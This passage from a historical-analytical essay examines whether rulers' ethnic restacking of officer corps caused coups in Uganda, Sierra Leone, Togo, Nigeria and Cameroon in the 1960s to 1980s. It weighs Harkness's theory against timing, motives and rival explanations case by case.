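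Lindemann adds that the government hardly put its socialist proposals into practice and kept the army well supplied until the end, citing Chick and another reply to Lofchie, Gershenberg's *A Further Comment on the 1971 Uganda Coup*. This objection is weaker than it appears, because Lofchie's officers, like Harkness's, could have acted on losses they only expected. A more serious problem for Lofchie's argument is that the threat to incomes applied across the army, while the two sides in the fighting largely followed ethnic lines. Obote's brother, Major Philip Obote, was among the officers captured in the northern region of Karamoja, where as many as 1,000 soldiers may have held out for the old government.

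Martin offers a third account, in which the coup resembles a strike by soldiers defending the army's interests as an organisation. He finds the ethnic explanation unconvincing because a largely northern army overthrew a northern-led government. The split between West Nile and the Langi and Acholi answers most of that objection. But the soldiers' own broadcast, which listed 17 complaints about the old regime, gives Martin some support. Chick counts three about the army: its poor equipment, its confused chain of command, and the government's attempts to weaken it by setting up rival security services. The last complaint fits both the ethnic explanation and Martin's, since the General Service Unit was a rival to the army and also largely Langi.

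Obote said that Amin seized power to avoid prosecution. He cited a recent Auditor-General's report on unauthorised army spending, accused Amin of embezzling £2 million, and said that a forthcoming court case would prove that Amin had arranged Okoya's murder. Amin denied it and produced seven men who, he said, had been tortured to make them accuse him. A witness quoted by the Daily Monitor also remembers a problem over embezzled army funds, but puts the sum at 3 million shillings, far less than £2 million. The same witness says that Amin feared Obote would replace him and began telling other officers that only the Acholi and Langi counted in the army.

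That testimony suggests how a personal feud and an ethnic grievance could both contribute to a coup. Pending inquiries gave Amin a reason to act regardless of how other West Nilers were treated. But he needed followers, and the inquiries gave them no reason to act. An officer who cared nothing for Amin's legal troubles might still have joined him after seeing the demotions of October 1970.

Some also suspected foreign governments. Obote blamed Israel, which had a small military training mission in Uganda, and Israel dismissed the charge as nonsense. In the Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the 1971 Uganda Coup*, a journalist who visited the country that November says he searched for years for evidence of American involvement and found none. He also recalls that diplomats had noticed little preparation for a coup, which is consistent with Amin's claim that he acted at short notice.

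### Amin's own restacking

Within weeks the Langi and Acholi had become the threatened groups. Soldiers from West Nile slaughtered large numbers of them in 1971 and 1972, according to Country Studies' *Military Rule Under Amin*, and then the Kakwa fought the Lugbara. Amin came to rely on Nubians, a Muslim community with roots in Sudan, and on former rebels from southern Sudan, and he enlarged the army several times over. By 1977, according to Lindemann's figures, Kakwa, Nubian and Sudanese officers held 60 percent of the 22 top army posts. Muslims held 80 percent of these posts but made up about 5 percent of the population.

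The killing extended far beyond the army. Estimates of deaths under Amin range from 100,000 to 300,000. The political scientist Ali Mazrui argued that local, uncontrolled violence killed more people than the regime's deliberate repression.

Lindemann lists eight attempted coups against Amin, with one in July 1971, two each in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and one in June 1977. Harkness counts at least seven. All of them failed, and Amin lost power only when Tanzania invaded in 1979. Lindemann therefore classes Amin's rule as coup avoidance and attributes this to the ethnic match between government and army. Measured by attempts, however, Amin's eight-year rule would rank among the most unstable in Africa.

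Accounts of the plotters' ethnicity conflict. Lindemann attributes most of the attempts to Lugbara officers whom Amin was purging and gives March 1974 as the main example. But Mugabe, in *Senior officers Arube, Aseni attempt to overthrow Amin*, identifies the two chief plotters in that attempt, Brigadier Charles Arube and Lieutenant-Colonel Elly Aseni, as Kakwa from Amin's home area. They wanted to eliminate the foreigners in the army. If Mugabe is right, being Kakwa did not keep them loyal to Amin once he began to favour outsiders. They may still have feared that Sudanese soldiers would displace them.

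Obote returned to power in 1980 and repeated his earlier mistake. When his chief of staff, Oyite-Ojok, died in 1983, Obote promoted another Langi over more senior Acholi officers. Lindemann writes that the Acholi came to believe Obote was trying to eliminate them. Acholi commanders overthrew him in July 1985, in a coup that Amin's legal troubles cannot explain.

### Sierra Leone: Margai's officers

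In Sierra Leone the main ethnic rivalry was between the Mende of the south and east and the Temne of the north, each about 30 percent of the population. Albert Margai, a Mende, became prime minister in April 1964 after the death of his half-brother Milton, who had led the country to independence in 1961. He wanted a one-party state under his Sierra Leone People's Party (SLPP). The opposition All People's Congress (APC), led by Siaka Stevens, drew much of its support from the north.

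According to *The Ethnic Army and the State*, Harkness's 2016 article on Sierra Leone and Cameroon, Margai ended British control of the army in 1966, and the Mende share of the officer corps rose from 26 percent in 1964 to 52 percent by 1967. Brigadier David Lansana, a Mende close to Margai, commanded the army.

The article's 1964 percentages for the different groups add up to more than 100, so at least one is too high. If the Mende figure is too high, the true rise in the Mende share was steeper. doc.surf's *1967 Sierra Leonean coups d'état* records complaints at the time that Margai favoured the Mende, which supports the claim that their share rose but doesn't show by how much.

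Doubling the Mende share did not require mass dismissals. Suppose there were 100 officers in 1964, 74 of them from other groups. With all 74 still serving, the Mende would reach 52 percent if the officer corps grew to about 154 and every new officer was Mende. If the 1964 count included British officers, their departure would have made the change easier still. Officers from other groups could have kept their jobs while nearly all new commissions went to Mende. By 1966 they had good reason to expect that senior posts would also go to Mende officers.

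By Harkness's dating, the government foiled a coup plot in January 1967 and then purged Temne officers, as the theory predicts. But a foiled plot leaves historians little evidence to examine, and the government that reported this one used it to remove officers it already distrusted, two months before an election it might lose. Amin's secret meeting raises the same difficulty, because plotters, like rulers, benefit from claiming that the enemy was about to strike.

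### Three coups in thirteen months

Harkness's short account runs the events of 1967 and 1968 together, and they need separating because different soldiers acted for different reasons.

Sierra Leone voted on 17 March 1967. The APC won 32 of the 78 seats in parliament and the SLPP 28, according to University of Central Arkansas' *41. Sierra Leone (1961-present)*. The remaining 18 belonged to independents and to paramount chiefs, who usually supported the government of the day. After failing to arrange a coalition, the governor-general appointed Stevens prime minister on 21 March. Lansana seized power the same day, when Stevens had held the job for about ten minutes, according to Time's 1968 article *Sierra Leone*. Lansana called on all the newly elected members, including the chiefs, to meet on 23 March and choose a prime minister.

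Lansana commanded the army and owed much to Margai, and nobody had excluded him from anything. His coup fits the theory only if he expected Stevens to reverse Margai's appointments, which would have been reasonable to expect after three years of Mende favouritism. He could equally have acted from loyalty to Margai, or because he thought the governor-general had no right to appoint anyone before the chiefs' votes were in. The appointment of Stevens would have triggered any of these motives, so the coup's timing does not distinguish between them.

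On 23 March other senior officers arrested Lansana. *Army Coup in Sierra Leone*, an NZPA-Reuter report from Freetown the next day, says they had also detained Margai and Stevens. The officers formed a National Reformation Council, which *Elections and Coups in Sierra Leone, 1967* describes as five army officers and two senior police officials. The council said it wanted to prevent ethnic violence and investigate corruption under Margai. It did not restore Margai, as a Mende faction might have done, or let Stevens take office. Ethnic exclusion therefore explains the coup poorly, since the officers removed the leaders of both sides.

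Sergeants led the third coup, a mutiny in April 1968 in an army of 1,600 men. It broke out first in the town of Daru and then in Freetown, and at least twelve people died. Time and First both give low pay as a grievance, and Time adds poor living conditions. The mutineers locked up all the officers, whether or not they were Mende. They then summoned Colonel John Bangura, a northerner serving at the embassy in Washington, to head an interim council, and the army handed power to Stevens before the end of the month. According to Time, Stevens may have encouraged the mutiny from exile in Guinea. If he did, the coup had a political purpose as well as the soldiers' complaints behind it, but it was still not a revolt by officers who feared losing their positions.

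### Stevens and the attempt of 1971

With all the officers in prison, Stevens could rebuild the officer corps without resistance from them, which few rulers could do. Harkness recounts that Stevens restacked it, this time in favour of his own group, the Limba, a smaller northern people.

In March 1971 Bangura, who had become the army's commander, tried to overthrow Stevens. Part of the army stayed loyal, Guinea sent troops to protect Stevens, and a court sentenced Bangura to death. Like Amin, Bangura had turned against a ruler he had helped into a dominant position. The attempt also shows the limits of treating "northerners" as a single bloc, since northern officers shared an interest in removing Margai's Mende appointees but not in what replaced them.

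However, it is hard to show that the Limba ascendancy came before the attempt. Joseph Momoh, the Limba officer who later commanded the army, rose to the top only after Bangura's fall. Some of the stacking may therefore have been more a response to the attempt than a cause of it. To show that Bangura acted from fear of exclusion, a historian would need evidence of appointments or dismissals in 1969 and 1970 that alarmed non-Limba officers. Without that evidence, a commander's ambition would be enough to explain the attempt.

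### Reading motive from timing

The dates of events can show that a coup has been attributed to the wrong motive. For example, Lansana supposedly represented an excluded group, but he was in command. The time between warning and action is less helpful for identifying motives.

| Officers at risk | Likely first warning | What they did | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and other West Nile officers, Uganda | Demotions, October 1970 | Coup, January 1971 | About three months |
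| Acholi officers, Uganda | Promotion of a Langi after Oyite-Ojok's death in 1983 | Coup, July 1985 | Under two years |
| Officers outside the Mende, Sierra Leone | Mende recruitment, from 1964 | Alleged plot, January 1967 | Up to about three years |
| Lansana and Margai's other appointees, Sierra Leone | Appointment of Stevens, 21 March 1967 | Coup, 21 March 1967 | Hours |

Any coup in the 1960s or 1970s was probably preceded by some ethnic appointment within the previous three years. If intervals of hours and of nearly three years both count in favour of the theory, timing alone can hardly count against it. A fairer test would fix the length of the dangerous period in advance, or compare the months after a demotion with months that didn't follow one.

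Choosing the ethnic boundary after the event creates a similar problem. Before January 1971, First saw a northern government with a northern army and expected their shared regional origin to protect the government. After the coup, Lindemann and Harkness could see that the important division was between West Nile and the rest of the north. Their evidence was good and included recruitment patterns from before the coup, but many armies contain some ethnic division that would look decisive if a coup happened to split the army along it.

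Letters, diaries or interrogation records from junior officers would be better evidence of motive than Amin's broadcasts. They could show whether officers who faced no court case and had no prospect of becoming president joined the coup because they expected to lose their commissions.

Writers chose to study Uganda and Sierra Leone because coups had happened there, so the two cases cannot be used to estimate how often restacking leads to a coup. A ruler who replaced his officers without trouble would leave a less dramatic record.

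## Case studies: Togo and Nigeria

Neither Togo nor Nigeria had a ruler who was clearly replacing serving officers when its first coup came, although both countries often appear in lists of African coups provoked by restacking. The men who killed Togo's president in January 1963 were mostly veterans who wanted places in the army. The majors who attacked Nigeria's government in January 1966 objected to its corruption and to the way it was using the army. Nigeria's second coup, in July 1966, fits Harkness's theory better, because northern soldiers feared what their Igbo colleagues would do next.

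Harkness's theory is about serving officers, who have posts to lose and troops to command. Evidence that a government kept people out of the army is therefore not enough to show that it was restacking the army.

### Togo's northern army

Togo's main political division was between the Ewe and Mina of the south and the poorer peoples of the north, the largest of whom were the Kabye (Kabre in older books). The Ewe were about 44 percent of the population and the Kabye 23 percent. Schools and cash crops had come to the south first. Educated Ewe could find work as civil servants, so few of them wanted to be soldiers.

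France governed Togo under United Nations supervision and could not conscript men there. Young Kabye who wanted an army career evaded the recruitment restrictions by crossing into Dahomey and enlisting as Dahomeans, according to Decalo's *The Institutionalization of Military Rule*. At independence in 1960, the new national army had 250 men, most of them Kabye, under French officers. Its only mid-ranking Togolese officer, Major Kléber Dadjo, was also Kabye.

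President Sylvanus Olympio, whose party was largely Ewe, therefore had almost no officer corps to restack. Togo is also hard to classify under Harkness's coding. Its army had one senior Togolese officer, so it could count as matched because it had no officer corps of its own yet, or as unmatched because northerners dominated the corps it had.

### The veterans' demand

Olympio thought an army absurd and expensive. When France ended its war in Algeria in 1962 and cut its colonial forces, Togolese soldiers came home with combat experience and few other skills. They were still waiting for their French pensions, and many people despised them for having fought against other colonies' independence. Olympio refused to enlist them. By First's count there were 626 of them, and enlisting them all would have made the army three and a half times as large.

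Cost explains that refusal well enough, but it is a weaker explanation for Olympio's later one. The veterans reduced their minimum demand to places for the sixty best-qualified men, and he rejected this too, although it would have enlarged the army by only about a quarter. Time's *Togo*, a report from shortly after the coup, blames his cost-cutting and his insistence on a limit of 250 men. Mediapart also gives the budget as his reason, and adds that the French ambassador, Henri Mazoyer, had mediated between the veterans and the government.

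The veterans could have done little without key men in the army, who gave them support and weapons. Decalo writes that Kabye sergeants in the army felt out of place in the south and thought southerners discriminated against them. The sergeants also wanted a bigger army, as did their French officers, who had little hope of promotion in a force of one company. These serving soldiers had grievances about promotion and treatment, but Decalo mentions no plan to dismiss them.

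The case would look different if Olympio had meant to expand the army with southerners. Skinner (2019), in *West Africa's first coup*, writes that the veterans faced exclusion from a second infantry battalion, which raises the question of who would have filled it. But neither Skinner nor Decalo records a plan to recruit Ewe for it, and Ewe attitudes to soldiering suggest that volunteers would have been hard to find. Even if Olympio had such a plan, it would at first have reduced the northerners' share of the army without removing the men already serving. Those soldiers could have taken it as a warning of worse to come, but there would need to be evidence that they knew about it.

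### The killing of Olympio

On the night of 12–13 January 1963, the rebels arrested several ministers and went to Olympio's house. At about 7:10 the next morning, the American vice consul, Richard Storch, saw Olympio standing near the gate of the United States embassy in shorts and a vest. Soldiers were guarding the street, and Olympio was not trying to escape. They killed him there. Two days later a sergeant, Étienne Eyadéma, told two journalists that he had fired the shots. The rebels' committee then announced that Olympio had died while trying to flee, which Storch's account contradicts.

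The rebels installed Nicolas Grunitzky, Olympio's brother-in-law and political rival, as president. Within days, Grunitzky promised to triple the size of the army. The veterans' leader, former master sergeant Emmanuel Bodjollé, became the army's commander, and Eyadéma became a major. The settlement gave the rebels jobs, better pay and commissions, which is roughly what they had demanded.

Skinner warns against accepting this story of soldiers with no politics too readily, because it suited almost every government involved. Grunitzky wanted to avoid an international inquiry, and France and Ghana wanted to stop accusations that they had helped. French officials disliked Olympio, who planned to take Togo out of the franc zone, the currency area that France backed. The French writer Verschave gathered evidence that Georges Maîtrier, a French security adviser, was in contact with the rebels just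 before the coup. One rebel later claimed that Maîtrier had offered Eyadéma money to get rid of Olympio, but nobody has corroborated this. The historian Alexander Keese searched the French archives and found no real proof that France was behind the coup.

Others suspected Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, who wanted to unite Togo with Ghana. Grunitzky had met Nkrumah in Accra in November 1962, and Skinner finds Ghanaian records of repeated attempts to weaken Olympio, but no proof of a plot to kill him. In January 2026, on the anniversary of the killing, a Togolese opposition party called it the root of the country's impunity and lies, according to Timbuktu Institute's *Togo* (2026), and France faced new demands to open its archives.

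New evidence of French or Ghanaian help would change the account of who made the coup possible, but the coup would still not be a case of restacking, because the rebels were not officers whom Olympio was about to replace.

### Eyadéma's takeover in 1967

The leaders of the 1963 coup were at risk because Olympio's former followers wanted to arrest his killers and try them for murder. These followers grew more confident as Grunitzky's government weakened. In November 1966 Noé Kutuklui, the secretary-general of Olympio's old party, occupied the radio station in Lomé, the capital, and called for demonstrations. Senior administrators supported him, and someone printed his leaflets on government presses, but soldiers cleared the streets.

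On 13 January 1967, four years to the day after Olympio's killing, the army removed Grunitzky, and Eyadéma soon became president. Decalo attributes the coup mainly to the danger that Eyadéma and his fellow conspirators would face if a southern government took office. Like the officers in Harkness's theory, they used their troops before a new government could remove them from command and imprison them.

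The officers were in danger, however, more because of what they had done in 1963 than because of their ethnicity. One member of the inner group, Assila, was an Ewe who shared the risk of prosecution with his Kabye colleagues. Eyadéma kept him in senior posts until 1972, even during the two years he spent ill in a Paris sanatorium. The officers feared whoever would succeed Grunitzky, who was not trying to remove them himself.

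Eyadéma then had no need to restack the army. The officers who had promoted themselves in 1963 were already Kabye, as were most of the soldiers. The force grew to more than 1,800 men by the mid-1970s, which allowed him to reward Kabye soldiers without taking posts from anyone else. Decalo finds that promotions after 1963 became routine and showed no excessive favouritism, which helped to keep the officers united.

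Favouritism is easier to see in the cabinet. In Grunitzky's last government, Ewe ministers held 70 percent of the posts and Kabye ministers 20 percent. Under Eyadéma the Ewe share fell to 25 percent and the Kabye share rose to 42 percent. Southerners lost much of their power, but they were poorly placed to resist because few of them commanded soldiers and most of those in the army were in service units. Kutuklui plotted from exile in Dahomey, without success.

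### Nigeria's officers and the quotas

At independence, Nigeria was a federation of three regions, each with a dominant people: the Hausa and Fulani in the North, the Yoruba in the West and the Igbo in the East. A fourth region, the Mid-West, was added in 1963. The North had more than half the population, and a northern party led the federal government under the prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa. Ahmadu Bello, the North's premier and Sardauna of Sokoto, was more powerful than Balewa.

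The army was largely northern, but most of its first Nigerian officers were southerners because officer training required secondary schooling, which was scarce in the North. By the mid-1960s, the Igbo in particular were heavily over-represented among the majors. *The Coup d'état and Its Effect on Army Cohesion* (Abdulrahman and Mang, 2017) traces the army's weak cohesion partly to its colonial origins. The division between northern soldiers and southern officers is a good example, because the British had never planned for the two groups to govern a country together.

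In the early 1960s Nigeria's federal government extended regional quotas to officer recruitment. The North received half of the new places, and the East and West a quarter each. The quotas were meant to balance ethnic representation, according to *A historical and sociological study of the Nigerian Air Force (1962–1970)* (2022). Northern politicians could defend them as fair because half was close to the North's share of the population. But a southern candidate with better examination results could see them as a northern government's attempt to pack the army with northerners.

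*Today they are going to kill us* (2026) argues that quotas lowered professional standards, bred resentment and made factional politics acceptable in an army that had previously promoted on merit. It distinguishes ethnic and regional divisions from those between officers who had attended different schools and training courses. "Merit" fairly describes how the army had chosen officers, but it is less accurate for ordinary soldiers, since colonial recruiters had long preferred some peoples to others.

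Quotas of this kind change the junior ranks of an officer corps first. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 81 African officers of January 1961 were northerners, and that the army then commissioned 60 Nigerians a year, half of them from the North. After four years, 130 of the 321 Nigerian officers, or 40 percent, would be northerners. The number of southern officers would also have risen, from 71 to 191, and none would have lost a job. Nearly all the northerners would still be lieutenants or captains, so southerners would remain in charge of most units for years.

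The majors of 1966 had much less reason to worry about promotion than a southern lieutenant, who might reasonably have worried about his chances in 1975. The majors had joined before the quotas had much effect and had risen fast as the British left. In 1965 Balewa's government made the most important appointment of the period, choosing Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, an Igbo from the south, as the first Nigerian to command the army. It is unlikely to have done so if it was trying to drive Igbo officers out.

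### The majors' coup of January 1966

First traces the plot to August 1965, when Majors Donatus Okafor and Emmanuel Ifeajuna and Captain Oji shared their anger at the country's politics and its effect on the army. By November they had recruited four more majors, including Chukwuma Kaduna Nzeogwu, an instructor at the military academy in the northern city of Kaduna. They excluded everyone above the rank of major, including Igbo colonels, because senior officers might have betrayed the plan or taken control of it.

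The immediate cause was violence in the Western Region. Supporters of the regional premier, Samuel Akintola, rigged an election there in October 1965, which led to months of killing and arson. The plotters believed that the Sardauna and Akintola were about to use the army to crush the opposition in the region, and they brought the coup forward to prevent it. Like Harkness's threatened officers, they had a deadline, but they expected an operation against civilians in the West rather than a purge of the army.

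The plotters struck in the early hours of 15 January. In Kaduna, Nzeogwu had been taking soldiers on exercises for a week, so armed men in the streets attracted no suspicion. He told the soldiers the real purpose only when they were on the road that night. They killed the Sardauna and the two most senior officers in the city. In Lagos, the federal capital, Ifeajuna's men seized Balewa and the finance minister and killed both, though the plan had been to make Balewa broadcast his resignation. Other soldiers killed Akintola in Ibadan.

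Ironsi escaped. He was out at a party when an armed group came to his house, and the wife of a kidnapped officer telephoned to warn him soon after he returned. He used his pistol and personal authority to win over the guards at police headquarters, then the battalion outside the city and then the federal guard. When Okafor arrived to rally the federal guard, the regimental sergeant-major told him that Ironsi had left orders to shoot him. The coup failed in Lagos within hours, but Nzeogwu held Kaduna for three days before agreeing to surrender. On 16 January the remaining cabinet ministers handed power to Ironsi.

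In his broadcast from Kaduna, Nzeogwu named the enemy as swindlers, bribe-takers, tribalists and nepotists, and promised a country free of corruption. He did not mention quotas or the careers of Igbo officers. A plotter would have had good reason to hide such a motive, so the majors' plans for after the coup are better evidence of their aims than the speech. They meant to release Obafemi Awolowo, the imprisoned Yoruba opposition leader, and make him head of an interim government. Nzeogwu left the northern ministries under the civil servants who had run them the week before.

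### The case for an Igbo plot

Many northerners came to believe that the coup had been an Igbo bid to dominate Nigeria. They pointed first to the plotters' ethnicity. Six of the seven men whom First places in the inner circle were Igbo, and the other, Major Adewale Ademoyega, was Yoruba.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because so many majors were Igbo. If a plotter had picked seven officers at random from a group that was two-thirds Igbo, the chance of getting at least six Igbo would have been about 26 percent. If half the group were Igbo, the chance would have been about 6 percent. The plotters did not pick at random, however. First describes a small, closed group of men who knew one another from school and army courses. Such friendships would produce an Igbo majority more often than chance would, even if nobody was thinking about ethnicity.

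Northerners found it harder to overlook who had been killed. The rebels killed seven senior officers: four northerners, two westerners and one Igbo, Lieutenant-Colonel Arthur Unegbe, who died because he refused to hand over the keys to an armoury. The politicians they killed included the two leading northerners and the western premier, while the Igbo premiers of the East and Mid-West survived.

First gives several reasons for the imbalance that do not require an ethnic plan. Nzeogwu said the majors had agreed to shoot all the regional premiers, including Michael Okpara in the East, and was furious that nobody had shot Okpara. The majors could not agree on a full list of victims and left the decision to each local commander. In the East, the officer who received the order to arrest ministers was a northerner who could not confirm it and only surrounded their houses. Ironsi then flew a loyal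 officer to the East before the plotters could arrive by road. No troops were stationed in the Mid-West.

Igbo officers also did much to defeat the coup. Ironsi did so in Lagos, and in Kano Lieutenant-Colonel Chukwuemeka Odumegwu Ojukwu seized the airport, rejected the majors' orders and stopped banks from sending Nzeogwu money for his soldiers' pay. Believers in the plot said that Ironsi had only pretended to be surprised and that Ojukwu and Nzeogwu had fallen out. Evidence could not test their account, because they could explain any Igbo officer's behaviour in this way.

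Ruth First was openly sympathetic to the radicals of Nzeogwu's generation, and her sources included friends of the plotters. But the official case against them is more suspect, because Nigeria's government published its claim of an Igbo plot only in January 1967, after northern soldiers had overthrown Ironsi and needed a justification. It never released the full report on the interrogations.

### Ironsi's six months

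Whatever the majors had intended, they had removed most of the North's senior officers and left an Igbo general, Ironsi, in power. Ironsi seems to have understood the danger. He made Major Hassan Katsina, the son of a northern emir, military governor of the North, and chose Lieutenant-Colonel Yakubu Gowon, also a northerner, as army chief of staff over a more senior Yoruba officer. In First's view, Ironsi's instinct throughout was to placate the North.

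In the spring of 1966 Ironsi promoted a group of majors to lieutenant-colonel, and by the usual count 18 of the 21 were Igbo. He may have promoted by seniority, as his defenders say. Because so many majors were Igbo and several northern colonels were dead, seniority would have produced a largely Igbo list. But northern captains could not know Ironsi's reasons, and they saw that the coup had created vacancies by killing northerners and that Igbo officers were filling the senior ranks.

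Ironsi's treatment of the January plotters made this worse. He imprisoned them but did not bring them to trial. Southerners wanted him to release them as heroes, and northern soldiers wanted a court martial for the murder of their commanders. By July the military council had decided to try them no later than October, but Ironsi was overthrown before any trial took place.

On 24 May Ironsi issued Decree No. 34, which abolished the regions and merged their civil services into one. He presented it as a way to end regional rivalry. Northern civil servants and students took it to mean that better-educated southerners would compete for their jobs, and within days mobs in northern cities were killing Igbo residents. The decree threatened to shut northerners out of government jobs, but it dismissed no northern officers. It contributed to the July coup by persuading northerners, including soldiers,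 that Ironsi's whole programme had an ethnic purpose.

Ifeajuna killed Brigadier Zakariya Maimalari, the northerner he served as staff officer, on the first night of the January coup. But First records a rumour that Maimalari had survived by hiding in Dahomey, had telephoned Ironsi a fortnight later, and had then come back and been shot forty-seven times. The story made Ironsi personally responsible for the murder, and Maimalari's men believed it. There were also rumours that Igbo officers were preparing to kill the northerners they had missed.

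### The counter-coup of July 1966

On the night of 28 July, northern soldiers at Abeokuta, north of Lagos, killed their Igbo superiors, and the revolt spread to garrisons in Ibadan, Lagos and the North. In Ibadan the mutineers seized Ironsi and his host, the western governor Adekunle Fajuyi, and killed both. Over the following days they hunted down Igbo officers and men, killing around two hundred soldiers from the East. They also took revenge on the January plotters, burying alive Major Okafor, whom Ironsi had imprisoned in Benin.

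Lieutenants, captains and sergeants carried out much of the coup. Their most prominent leader, Murtala Muhammed, was a lieutenant-colonel whom Ironsi had promoted that year, so he at least had no personal reason to complain of exclusion. Some of the rebels at first wanted the North to leave the federation. Gowon became head of state after three days and kept the country together until the East, under Ojukwu, seceded as Biafra the following year.

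Revenge and fear are difficult to separate here because the same events produced both. A soldier who had lost his commander in January had a motive for revenge whether or not he felt safe, and rumours of a second massacre gave him a reason to act quickly. Officers who wanted only to punish the January plotters could have pressed Ironsi for the promised trials or attacked the prisons. The mutineers instead attacked Igbo soldiers in general, including men who had helped suppress the majors' coup. This suggests they saw the whole group as a threat, although collective revenge would have led to many of the same killings.

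Whatever its motive, the coup changed the officer corps far more abruptly than the quotas or Ironsi's promotions had. Northern soldiers murdered Igbo officers and the survivors fled east, which in a few weeks produced a change that would have taken a government many years of recruitment. In August the regions' representatives agreed that soldiers should return to their regions of origin.

### Rank, generation and friendship

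In *The Nigerian military*, the classic study of these officers, the political scientist Robin Luckham (1971) asks how an army built on the British model could disintegrate less than six years after independence. He looks for causes in strains within the organisation as well as in ethnicity. Authority in such an army depends on juniors accepting their seniors' right to command. The British had left so quickly that the seniors were hardly older than their subordinates. In January 1966 Nzeogwu was 28, and Lieutenant-Colonels Gowon and Ojukwu were 31 and 32.

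Majors in that position had few senior posts to look forward to, because the men above them would not retire for decades. They were also close to others in their intake, with whom they had trained and shared a mess. Luckham argued that bonds between officers of the same generation could compete with obedience to superiors. These bonds explain some features of the January coup that ethnicity does not. The plotters were nearly all majors, they trusted a Yoruba classmate over an Igbo colonel, and they killed or tried to arrest the generals and brigadiers of every region.

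Ethnicity still had an indirect influence, because the timing of recruitment had made one generation of officers disproportionately Igbo. Outsiders were likely to see a conspiracy of friends within that generation as an Igbo conspiracy. According to First, the majors never considered this when they planned the coup.

In July the divisions of region and rank reinforced each other, because the officers whom northern lieutenants and sergeants resented for being Igbo were very often their superiors. Friendships from school and training also mattered, but by then they were mostly among northerners. Shared rank did little to protect Igbo lieutenants from northern ones. The January conspiracy had formed along generational lines, but six months later the army divided by region. The January killings are the most obvious cause of the change.

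In *Picking Sides*, Omeni argues that the army's disintegration developed over more than half a century, and begins the story in the mid-nineteenth century. This long history can explain why the army had a northern rank and file under southern officers and why soldiers were ready to suspect one another, but not why the army broke up in 1966 after holding together in 1964, when a disputed federal election nearly brought down the government and Ojukwu and other officers considered intervening.

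### Three verdicts

The Togolese coup of 1963 does not fit the theory that restacking the army triggers coups. Olympio refused to hire northern veterans, but there is no good evidence that he was replacing northern soldiers or meant to. The serving soldiers who helped the rebels wanted a larger army and better prospects in it. The case would partly fit the theory if there were proof that Olympio had planned to fill a second battalion with Ewe and that the sergeants knew about the plan.

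Nigeria's coup of January 1966 does not fit the pattern either, though it comes closer than Togo's. A northern-led government was using quotas to change the ethnic balance of new officers, and most of the plotters were Igbo, the group that stood to lose its lead. But the quotas did not affect the majors' own posts, an Igbo already commanded the army, and the plotters wanted to give power to a Yoruba politician. The quotas would deserve a larger part in the explanation if several majors had joined because they expected northerners to block their careers. Evidence of that would most likely be in the interrogation records, which Nigeria never published.

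The July 1966 coup partly fits Harkness's theory. Soldiers who still held their posts attacked another ethnic group because they expected it to destroy or displace them, which is the theory's central mechanism. But Ironsi was not restacking the army. He gave northerners some of the most sensitive posts, and the promotions that alarmed them have an innocent explanation. Harkness allows for officers who misread a ruler's intentions, so the case can support her account of fear. It is much weaker evidence that restacking causes coups, because the fear came mainly from an earlier coup.

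## Comparisons with countries that avoided an early coup

Uganda, Sierra Leone, Togo and Nigeria all had coups within a decade of independence, so they cannot serve as examples of how a ruler might change an army safely. Cameroon, Kenya, Tanganyika and Senegal got through their first decade without soldiers taking power, although the first three were building or rebuilding their armies. The danger lies in the transition period, between the first sign that a ruler will replace a force and the time when the new force can defeat the old one.

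In a paired comparison, researchers take two countries that are alike in most respects but differ in the suspected cause, and check whether the outcome also differs. Harkness's 2016 article pairs Sierra Leone with Cameroon. Both rulers favoured soldiers from their own region, but Sierra Leone's Albert Margai inherited officers from other groups, while Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, inherited hardly any. Sierra Leone had three coups in thirteen months. Ahidjo ruled for 22 years and then resigned.

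Sierra Leone and Cameroon both had ethnic favouritism, but only Sierra Leone had an early coup, so favouritism alone does not produce one. The comparison can't show which of the differences between the two countries mattered. In Sierra Leone, Margai faced an election he could lose, whereas in Cameroon, Ahidjo was fighting a civil war with emergency powers and the support of French soldiers.

### Cameroon's new army

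France governed most of Cameroon under United Nations supervision until 1 January 1960. The Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC), a nationalist movement, took up arms after the authorities banned it in 1955, and the national army began as a force to fight it. Ngouné (2022), in *Les forces d'appoint de l'armée camerounaise au temps du Maquis (1959-1969)*, dates the army to 11 November 1959, when the government hurriedly raised 300 men in three cities. Ahidjo, a Muslim Fulani from the north, had been prime minister since February 1958, so he took office before there was an army to inherit.

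In Harkness's account, France helped Ahidjo build a northern officer corps before independence, and nobody had to lose a post to make room for it. The seven weeks available were long enough to choose the first few officers but not to train many. In August 1963, Ahidjo was addressing only the second class of Cameroonian officer cadets. Most of the officer corps must have joined after independence, which still fits the theory because Ahidjo had controlled entry from the start.

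The small army could not hold the rebel areas alone, so French troops fought beside it and the authorities armed village self-defence groups. In the western district of Mbouda these groups had 7,320 members in 1959, while the three gendarmerie posts had 25 men. The groups were no threat to the government. Ngouné reproduces a list from December 1969 in which twelve groups received 25 cartridges each but only three received a gun. Even so, the groups probably allowed Ahidjo to enlarge the army slowly and choose its officers carefully.

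The officer corps may also have been less northern than Harkness suggests. According to The Median's *Cameroon armed forces* (2014), the army had only one general between 1973 and 1982, Pierre Semengue. The CIA's assessment *Cameroon* (1984) describes him as related by tribal origin and marriage to Paul Biya, Ahidjo's southern successor. The same assessment calls the officer corps "now southern dominated" in December 1984. Biya had promoted officers since 1982 and had just purged the army, which could account for part of the change, but two years is a short time to turn a northern officer corps into a southern one.

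Ahidjo seems to have relied at least as much on how he organised the army. The most senior officer commanded no units and answered to a northern civilian minister. The army had 6,500 men and the gendarmerie about as many, so each could check the other. Ahidjo also kept the training centres far from the capital, Yaoundé. He created a separate guard, filled it mainly with northerners, and stationed it near the palace.

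### The Republican Guard's revolt

Ahidjo resigned in November 1982, citing ill health, but stayed on as head of the only legal party. His successor, Biya, a southern Christian who had been his prime minister, soon dropped several Ahidjo loyalists from the cabinet and divided the north into three provinces. In August 1983 Biya took over the party as well. The following February a court sentenced Ahidjo, by then in France, to death for plotting against the government, though Biya later spared him.

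In early April 1984 Biya ordered the transfer of northern guardsmen out of Yaoundé. Part of the Republican Guard began a coup at about 3 a.m. on 6 April, according to the presidential address reprinted in Talking Drums (1984), a West African news magazine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cameroon tense as leader shows he's more radical than expected* identifies the alleged leader as the guard's second in command and reports that at least half of the 1,000-man force supported Biya. The CIA puts the guard at 2,000. On either figure, the rest of the armed forces heavily outnumbered the rebels, who could win only if most other troops stayed out of the fighting.

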